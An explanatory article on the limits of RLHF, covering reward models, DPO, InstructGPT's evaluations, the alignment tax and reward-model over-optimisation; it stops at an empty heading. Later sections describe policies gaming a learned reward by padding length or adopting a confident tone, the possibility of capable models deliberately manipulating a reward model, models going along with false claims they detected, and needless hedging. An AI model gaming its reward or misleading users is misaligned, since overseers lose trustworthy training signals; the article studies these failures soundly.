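# The limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an alignment method

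## How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or preference training, trains AI models on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first gain their knowledge and command of language from a long round of training on text, and RLHF then changes how they answer. Researchers consider RLHF a method for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

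In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, and this often goes wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected intermediate points without finishing the task, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. For a household robot, it is hard to say what the rule should be. In 2011 two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's comparisons instead. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to Atari games in 2017, and researchers soon extended it to language models, where one early use was summarising text.

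Most people now use "RLHF" to mean the three-step method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built these models from GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT, released later in 2022, using the same methods with small differences in data collection.

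### Why a text predictor does not follow instructions

GPT-3 learned from a single task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text. A model at this stage, called a base model, continues the text it is given. If that text is a request, a helpful answer is only one of the continuations that could plausibly follow on a web page.

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments instead, as if continuing a worksheet. When they asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it printed four multiple-choice options and stopped. They chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Base models have since become far larger but still continue text in this way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,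 Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

The model therefore has the knowledge, but its training gave it no reason to answer the question and then stop. Making the model bigger improves its predictions of web pages but doesn't necessarily make it a better assistant, which is why Ouyang and colleagues call the prediction objective "misaligned". They aimed instead for the model to follow user intent, meaning what the person who wrote a request wanted it to do, including unstated expectations such as that the answer should be true.

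### Demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they handled sensitive material. These contractors, called labelers, were paid to write example answers or to compare answers written by models. In the first step, they wrote good answers to prompts from a set of about 13,000. Many of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. The labelers wrote other prompts themselves, which was necessary at the start because few people were sending plain instructions to GPT-3.

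OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further on these prompts and answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but every example is now a request followed by a good response. This is enough to make the model answer requests instead of just continuing the text.

Writing good answers for a model to imitate is slow, and imitation rarely produces a model better than the people it imitates. Lambert adds that fine-tuning on these answers teaches the model one response to each prompt but not which responses to avoid. Comparing answers avoids some of these problems, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

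### The reward model

In the second step, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking produced from 6 pairwise comparisons, for four answers, to 36, for nine. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this step.

Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives an answer a single score predicting how much labelers would like it. Ouyang and colleagues took the fine-tuned model from the first step, removed the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and had the network output one number instead. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even when training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, partly because training was unstable for the largest reward models.

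Labelers never assign scores. The scores come from an assumption about how choices arise, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. The network's loss on each comparison, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the labeler made:

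loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

For a reward gap of 1, the model predicts that labelers will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, since e^(−1) is about 0.37 and σ(1) is therefore 1/1.37, or 0.73. The prediction is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the labeler picks the other one, in which case the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as strong. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

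The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A high score means that labelers would probably pick this answer over the alternatives, which could all be bad. The 73% figure could describe a group whose members each lean slightly towards answer A or one in which 73% firmly want A and 27% firmly want B, and the loss treats these two cases identically.

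### Training against the reward

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model serves as the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. For each prompt, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts at this stage and no human labels. The method is affordable because the reward model, trained on earlier human comparisons, removes the need for a person to read each new answer.

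The policy does not simply chase the score. It maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the starting model from the first step gave to it. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they are identical and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would seldom have written. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its price.

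Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty that holds the policy back. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that strays too far from them can earn high scores for poor answers. The penalty also preserves variety, because a policy trained only to maximise the score would settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it.

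This objective has an exact ideal solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 80% and answer B with probability 20%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β = 1, B's weight grows by a factor of 2.7, and after rescaling its probability is 40%. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and B's probability rises above 99.9%. A small β amplifies the extra point by the same amount whether it reflects a real preference or a mistake by the reward model.

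The formula also implies that an answer with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward. This fits what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, the view that later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. He thinks the theory fits light training recipes better than the heavy reinforcement learning that the leading developers now do.

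Nobody can compute the ideal policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so PPO approaches it by sampling. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary next-token training on web text, because RLHF alone had lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Labelers still preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

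### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut through the same mathematics. The formula for the ideal policy can be turned around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. The resulting loss has the same form as before, with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one. It requires neither a separate reward model nor newly sampled answers.

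Direct preference optimisation (DPO) made preference training feasible for groups without the engineering staff that PPO requires. Lambert dates its spread to late 2023, when developers of open models found that it needed a lower learning rate. DPO changes the training procedure, but it uses the same comparison data and still assumes that a single hidden score explains the comparisons.

### How the recipe has changed since 2022

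Preference training is now one part of post-training, which covers everything a developer does after the base model is finished. The largest companies do not publish their full training methods, so this account relies on Lambert's textbook and the technical reports of more open developers.

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model, instead of a human labeler, compares two answers according to a written principle. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. He also writes that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas AI judgements are consistent but have biases that run through the whole dataset. For example, language models tend to prefer their own answers. Developers therefore use both human and AI judgements.

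The principles have grown into long documents that specify how a developer's model should behave, and developers use them in training or grading. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024 and has trained its reasoning models to refer to written safety policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's constitution for Claude. Anthropic still uses human comparison too, since the same document mentions crowd workers who help to improve the models through "preference selection".

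The biggest shift is towards tasks that a computer can check. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a piece of code comes with tests, a program can give the reward without a model of human preferences. Lambert and his colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024. Since a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, many developers have dropped the KL penalty in these runs and let the policy move any distance from the starting model. For requests with no single right answer, some developers now write a rubric for each prompt and have a language model grade responses against it. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and also includes more subjective criteria such as clarity.

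DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, was trained in four stages that combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on worked reasoning, ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems until progress levelled off, and fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general requests. A last round of reinforcement learning combined rewards for checkable answers with scores from preference reward models. Some recipes from 2026 instead train separate specialist models, more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then train a single model to reproduce their skills.

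### What stands in for what

At three points, RLHF replaces something its developers care about with something they can measure.

Preference training uses a sample of prompts to represent everything people might ask. InstructGPT's customer prompts came from the Playground, and OpenAI left out prompts from finished products built on its models. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Training rewards the policy only on the sampled prompts, so its behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises. Later developers use far more prompts, and more varied ones, but their models still have to generalise beyond the sample.

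Preference training uses labelers' choices in place of users' wishes. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the labelers had not written the customers' prompts and could not see what a customer was building or what happened to an answer afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler could misunderstand what a user meant. The labelers also followed OpenAI's written instructions and asked its researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room, so their choices partly reflected the company's judgment. Using an AI judge with a written specification shifts the decision from the labeler to whoever wrote the specification, which brings it no closer to the user. Checkable tasks avoid the problem when the user wants only a correct answer, but many requests call for more than correctness.

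Finally, preference training reduces many people's values to a single score. The labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and to save money OpenAI had only one labeler judge each comparison in most cases. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about who is asking, so where people disagree, it can only score the competing answers closer together. Ouyang and colleagues thought it was impossible to align a system with everyone's preferences at once, and claimed only to have matched those of a particular group. The score can now come from AI judges or rubrics, but the policy still receives only one score for each answer.

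## What the InstructGPT tests covered and what they found

OpenAI tested InstructGPT mainly on the kinds of requests it had trained the model on. The results depend heavily on what those requests were and who judged the answers.

### The prompts

Ouyang and colleagues used a different mix of prompts at each training step. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts, and customers supplied 1,430. Customers supplied about 80% of the comparison prompts and all of the reinforcement learning prompts. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and kept no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer.

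Almost half of the customer prompts (45.6%) asked the model to generate text, such as an advertisement or a short story. Another 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and 8.4% were chat. Tasks that are easier to mark right or wrong were less common, with 3.5% of prompts asking the model to classify something and 2.6% asking a question about a supplied text.

A language classifier labelled about 96% of the data as English, but Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more because the classifier makes mistakes. The rest was in at least 20 other languages. Only about 1% of the comparison prompts asked for a moral judgement, so good results on this mix are weak evidence that the model handles moral disagreement well.

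### Preference results

In the main test, labelers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points).

GPT-3 does better with a few-shot prompt, which puts some worked examples before the request. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and OpenAI used the one with the highest reward model score. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this prompt 71% of the time. Fine-tuning on demonstrations also worked better than the few-shot prompt, and reinforcement learning improved the results further.

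Labelers preferred the answers of even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3, but this doesn't mean the small model knew more. They were judging how well each answer served the request, and GPT-3 often didn't attempt the request at all. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining (the original training on web text).

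The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them as plain instructions for earlier InstructGPT models. People using GPT-3 had learned instead to write the start of a text for it to continue. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rephrased as instructions. They used about a million examples from each, far more than InstructGPT's human data. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%. Academic collections consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training on requests like the customers' own seems to have been a large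 part of InstructGPT's advantage, so that advantage could shrink on other kinds of requests.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

In closed tasks, such as summarizing an article, the answer should use only information in the prompt. On closed tasks from customers, InstructGPT made something up about half as often as GPT-3, but it still did so in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The gain on general knowledge is harder to judge. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, which relies on human ratings, they call the improvement "small but significant" and report that the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the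 same size. In the acknowledgements, they thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated the gains. They measured truthfulness rather than honesty because measuring honesty would require knowing what the model "believes".

For toxicity, the researchers gave the models 5,000 sentence openings and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity rater. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the average scores for the largest models, where higher means more toxic:

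| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when instructed to be respectful, and it was much more toxic when instructed to be offensive. Human raters confirmed the results in the first two rows on a smaller sample. Training had made the model better at following both kinds of instruction but had not made it less toxic by default.

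The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as a mechanic who is "he" in one and "she" in the other. An unbiased model would give both the same probability. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and falls towards 0 as the model favours one sentence. On the gender pairs, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits and InstructGPT 0.737, about what a 79–21 split gives. When the prompt asked for a respectful response, InstructGPT's figure fell to 0.696, which counts as more bias. But the measure ignores which sentence the model favours, so a preference for the less stereotyped one counts as bias just as much. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that instructions made the model's probabilities more uneven, whether or not the sentence it favoured was the stereotyped one.

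Labelers also checked both models' answers to customers' prompts for sexual or violent content, encouragement of abuse, and insults to protected groups. Such content was too rare to show a difference between the models.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues call the drop in language-test scores after RLHF an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as intended. They worried that developers might avoid an alignment method that made their models less capable.

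The table gives scores for the largest models on four public benchmarks, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with them. SQuADv2 and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the continuation of a paragraph that makes sense.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF plus web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
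| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

The last column is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. Its training objective has an extra term:

γ · (average of log π(x) over samples x of pretraining text)

The pretraining term, weighted by γ, rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary web text well. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight web-text samples for every answer the policy wrote. This recovered most of the lost benchmark performance without lowering labelers' ratings much. The main exception was DROP without worked examples, where the score stayed at little more than half of GPT-3's. A model trained only on demonstrations also scored low there, at 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

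The researchers also tested an apparently simpler remedy on the smallest model, a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it started. Even when they raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy with the starting model only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve skills that those prompts never use.

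However, mixing in web text can reinforce bad habits found on the web. Researchers are still working on the trade-off. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before alignment training minus its score afterwards, and treats it as a problem of forgetting. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for comparisons that improve alignment while causing the least forgetting. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a loss of capability is not inevitable, since much depends on the data mixture and the strength of the reward.

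### What "held out" meant

OpenAI split its prompts by customer, so no customer supplied both training and test prompts. Otherwise a model could have done well just because it had trained on the same customer's template with a few words changed. But the test customers used the same Playground as the training customers, and both groups wrote mostly in English.

The company also hired labelers who had produced none of the training data. They came from the same two vendors but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did.

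In a related test of the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split the training labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and checked how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance. If they had mostly memorised individual labelers' quirks, their accuracy would have dropped much further.

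So the reward models had learned preferences that the labelers shared. But all five groups of labelers had passed the same screening, worked from the same instructions and consulted the same researchers. Some of the shared preferences may have come from the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that the effect of different instructions needs more study.

A generally aligned model would have to behave well when the platform, the language, the instructions and the judges all change. These experiments changed only the judges and the customers, within narrow limits. A minority can also consistently prefer the other answer without this being visible in the average. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that its sources of feedback "do not guarantee" alignment with any broader group, and that it had not yet studied requests on which people disagree.

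The main test was tougher in one respect than a repeat of training, because labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. By default, customers received updated models rather than the ones tested. The updated models were trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method.

### French, Swedish and code

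The evidence on how InstructGPT handles requests unlike its training data consists of examples. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one and GPT-3 didn't, though InstructGPT's frog crosses the Roman Forum on the way. InstructGPT also explained what a list in a piece of code stored, but Ouyang and colleagues note that the explanation wasn't quite correct. When they made the frog request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story in English but kept calling the frog a "groda", the Swedish word.

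These examples are encouraging because the model followed instructions in French and about code, though labelers had supervised almost none of either. GPT-3 could already do such tasks with careful prompting, so it was probably the habit of following requests that carried over. The examples don't show how reliable this was, because the researchers chose prompts that illustrated the behaviour and didn't count successes, although they didn't select among the answers. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages.

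Later researchers have measured this problem, which they call language confusion. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama3-8B frequently switches into an unintended language, usually English. Preference training can help if the data targets the problem. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), training models to prefer answers in a single language reduced the switching without hurting their scores on a Korean knowledge test. *TLPO* (2026) used a stricter standard, counting any English in the reply as a failure. The original models passed 63% of the time, DPO raised this to 73%, and the paper's own method raised it to 78%. However, every method tested made the models less accurate on general tasks.

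*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that reward models trained on English comparisons scored higher on average than ones trained in the target language. Even so, when *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested English-trained reward models on comparisons machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese, they picked the preferred answer only 57% to 68% of the time.

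### False premises and needless hedging

InstructGPT also failed on some simple questions in English. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories, and that some experts believed eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the training data contained few questions with false premises and that the model did not generalise well to them. Their guidelines for the final evaluation did say that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise. But a reward model learns little about such questions if labelers rarely see them.

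Newer models vary widely on this kind of question. Arena, which compares AI models, has published results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Across 88 model configurations, the share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 48%, and giving models more time to reason did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three language models that graded the answers, so its exact lead deserves some caution. The wide spread still suggests that developers can train models to reject such questions and that many had not done so.

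A model may also correct a false claim in one setting and accept it in another. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented eight models with 300 false claims. When the claims stood alone, the models corrected between 80% and 99% of them. The researchers then placed the same claims inside routine work tasks, with a description of the desired output and an instruction discouraging extra comments. The models now went along with between 19% and 90% of the claims they had previously corrected. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of all the claims when they stood alone, but only 10% when they were inside work tasks.

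This is a demanding test because the user asked for no extra comments, so a model that doesn't point out the error is partly following instructions. But the result complicates Ouyang and colleagues' explanation. When Chen and colleagues examined the internal activity of one open model, they found that it represented the false claim almost identically in both settings and assigned its wording about the same probability. The model appears to have detected the error but followed the task instructions anyway. If so, adding more false-premise questions to the training data won't be enough. The training would also need cases in which correcting the user conflicts with finishing the task.

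InstructGPT's second simple mistake was to hedge when the answer was fairly clear. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed the factors involved and said nobody could accurately predict the outcome, though the pumpkin would probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues traced this partly to their own instructions, which told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would then have learned to score hedging highly whether or not the answer was uncertain.

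Later models mostly have the opposite fault. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When the prompt didn't ask for confidence or doubt, only about 5% of answers expressed either. When the models did express certainty, they were wrong 47% of the time. The researchers also examined preference datasets and found that the people comparing answers were biased against those that expressed uncertainty. The same process can produce both faults. If people favour a tone, the reward model scores that tone highly, and the policy adopts it even where it doesn't fit the facts.

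*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) shows that the problem persists, with models hedging only 25% of their wrong answers. They hedged even fewer of their right answers (11%), so a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong. But users can't assume that an unhedged answer is right, because 40% of the unhedged answers were wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues reported a third weakness, which was that the models performed worse on requests that combine several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. They expected adversarial data collection, in which labelers search for a model's worst behaviour and the developer adds what they find to the training data, to greatly reduce the problems with false premises and hedging.

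### What OpenAI claimed and disclaimed

Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They described RLHF as a low-tax alignment method and valued having tested it on a real product, because earlier alignment research had been mostly theoretical or confined to small artificial problems. They also saw "some evidence" that instruction-following extends to tasks nobody supervised, which matters because people can't supervise a model on everything it does. They considered it an open question how well this would hold in more capable models.

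The researchers also wrote that the models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". The models still made up facts, produced toxic or biased text, and in most cases followed instructions that could lead to harm. The researchers did not claim that they, their labelers or their customers were the right people to decide how a model should behave. They acknowledged that their work on the models of the day did not directly address the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. They expected RLHF to be used alongside other measures, such as monitoring for misuse and limiting what customers may build. They advised using language models with great care or not at all in medical diagnosis, law enforcement, political advertising and decisions about credit, jobs or housing.

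## Why a learned reward fails away from its training data

OpenAI's five-group test showed that a reward model can predict the choices of labelers whose judgments it wasn't trained on. But the test changed only the labelers, while the prompts and answers came from the same collection. When developers train a policy against the reward model and release that policy, both the prompts and the answers can differ from those the labelers saw.

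### Two kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is later used on. Prompts shift because users and their requests change. A reward model trained mostly on English requests for advertisements and short stories may later be used to score answers to a question about Korean tax law. Developers can partly prepare for this by collecting comparisons on a wider range of prompts.

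Reinforcement learning shifts a model's answers away from those the reward model was trained on, even if users' requests never change. Labelers compare answers from early versions of the model, and training then pushes the policy towards answers that those versions would seldom have written. No labeler has compared anything like them, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model will typically be inaccurate on unfamiliar answers, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

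The generalisation gap of a reward model measures how much accuracy it loses in this way:

gap = accuracy on the comparison data − accuracy on the trained policy's answers

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. If a reward model is right on 72% of the pairs held back from its training, but on only 60% of pairs written by the trained policy, the gap is 12 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the same kind of gap using the reward model's loss instead of its accuracy. Measuring the gap requires people to compare the trained policy's answers. Developers who skip this step know only how well the reward model worked before training changed the answers.

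A reward model that is accurate on average can also fail because training searches for high scores, and a longer search is more likely to find the model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model scores 999 out of every 1,000 answers correctly but gives the remaining one, a bad answer, a higher score than any good answer. Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers from the policy will yield a bad one about 1% of the time. With the same reward model, picking from 1,000 answers will yield a bad one about 63% of the time.

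### The over-optimisation experiment

By 2022 researchers had often seen policies get worse after too much training against a reward model. Measuring the effect carefully would have taken a very large number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting them by replacing the humans with another reward model.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold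 score changed.

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is used, so the policy itself doesn't change. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Under both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. They call this overoptimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

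These formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score minus the starting policy's average gold score, so zero means no improvement. d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. α sets how much the policy gains at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish. Each method has its own α and β.

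Suppose the best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.2, values invented for illustration. At d = 1, the true reward is 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. It peaks where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = 2.5, where the reward is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The reward falls back to 0.8 by d = 4 and to zero at d = 5. At that point the optimisation has produced no net gain in true reward, even though the proxy score may be the highest yet.

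For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers. The peak at d = 2.5 is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and d = 5 to picking the best of about 200 billion, which is more than anyone would sample. Reinforcement learning can move much further, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. It also needs more distance to achieve the same improvement, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before declining.

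The best-of-n formula, which Gao and colleagues chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, also successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could go further before the gold score fell. In the invented example, halving β to 0.1 would move the peak to d = 5 and double its height to 2.5. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

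A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points and exploited the proxy to about the same extent. This comparison covers only two sizes, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in other environments where more capable agents were more likely to exploit a flawed reward, so capability may still matter.

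The experiment probably understates the problem in real training. The gold model and the proxies had the same architecture, so they may have made some of the same errors. Gao and colleagues also note that their setup leaves out error from the mismatch between labels and what people want. Their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

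DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same analysis to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. DPO still learns from a limited set of comparisons, and the policy can move beyond what they cover.

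### Length and other surface cues

Random errors in the reward model can explain only part of this pattern. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then choosing answers by score gives

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(noise))

where V is the variance. If quality varies four times as much as the noise, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality on average. The policy gets less than the score promises, but it never gets worse. Since the gold score did fall, something else must have been happening.

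Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that patterns in the comparison data stopped holding once the answers changed. In their example, the longer answer is better in nearly every pair that labelers see, so the reward model can do well by scoring long answers highly, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake. During training, the policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

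Length may not even have caused the better ratings. Zhao describes annotators who prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. These annotators value the qualifications, which tend to make answers longer. A policy can add words much more easily than useful qualifications.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting the score for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length, as did models that training kept closer to their starting point. A plausible explanation is that the policy can still exploit other cues when one is blocked. A confident tone may be one of them, since annotators tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty. Casper and colleagues suggest that if the base model's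 confident answers are also more often correct, the reward model will learn to reward confidence itself.

### Tests on unfamiliar preferences

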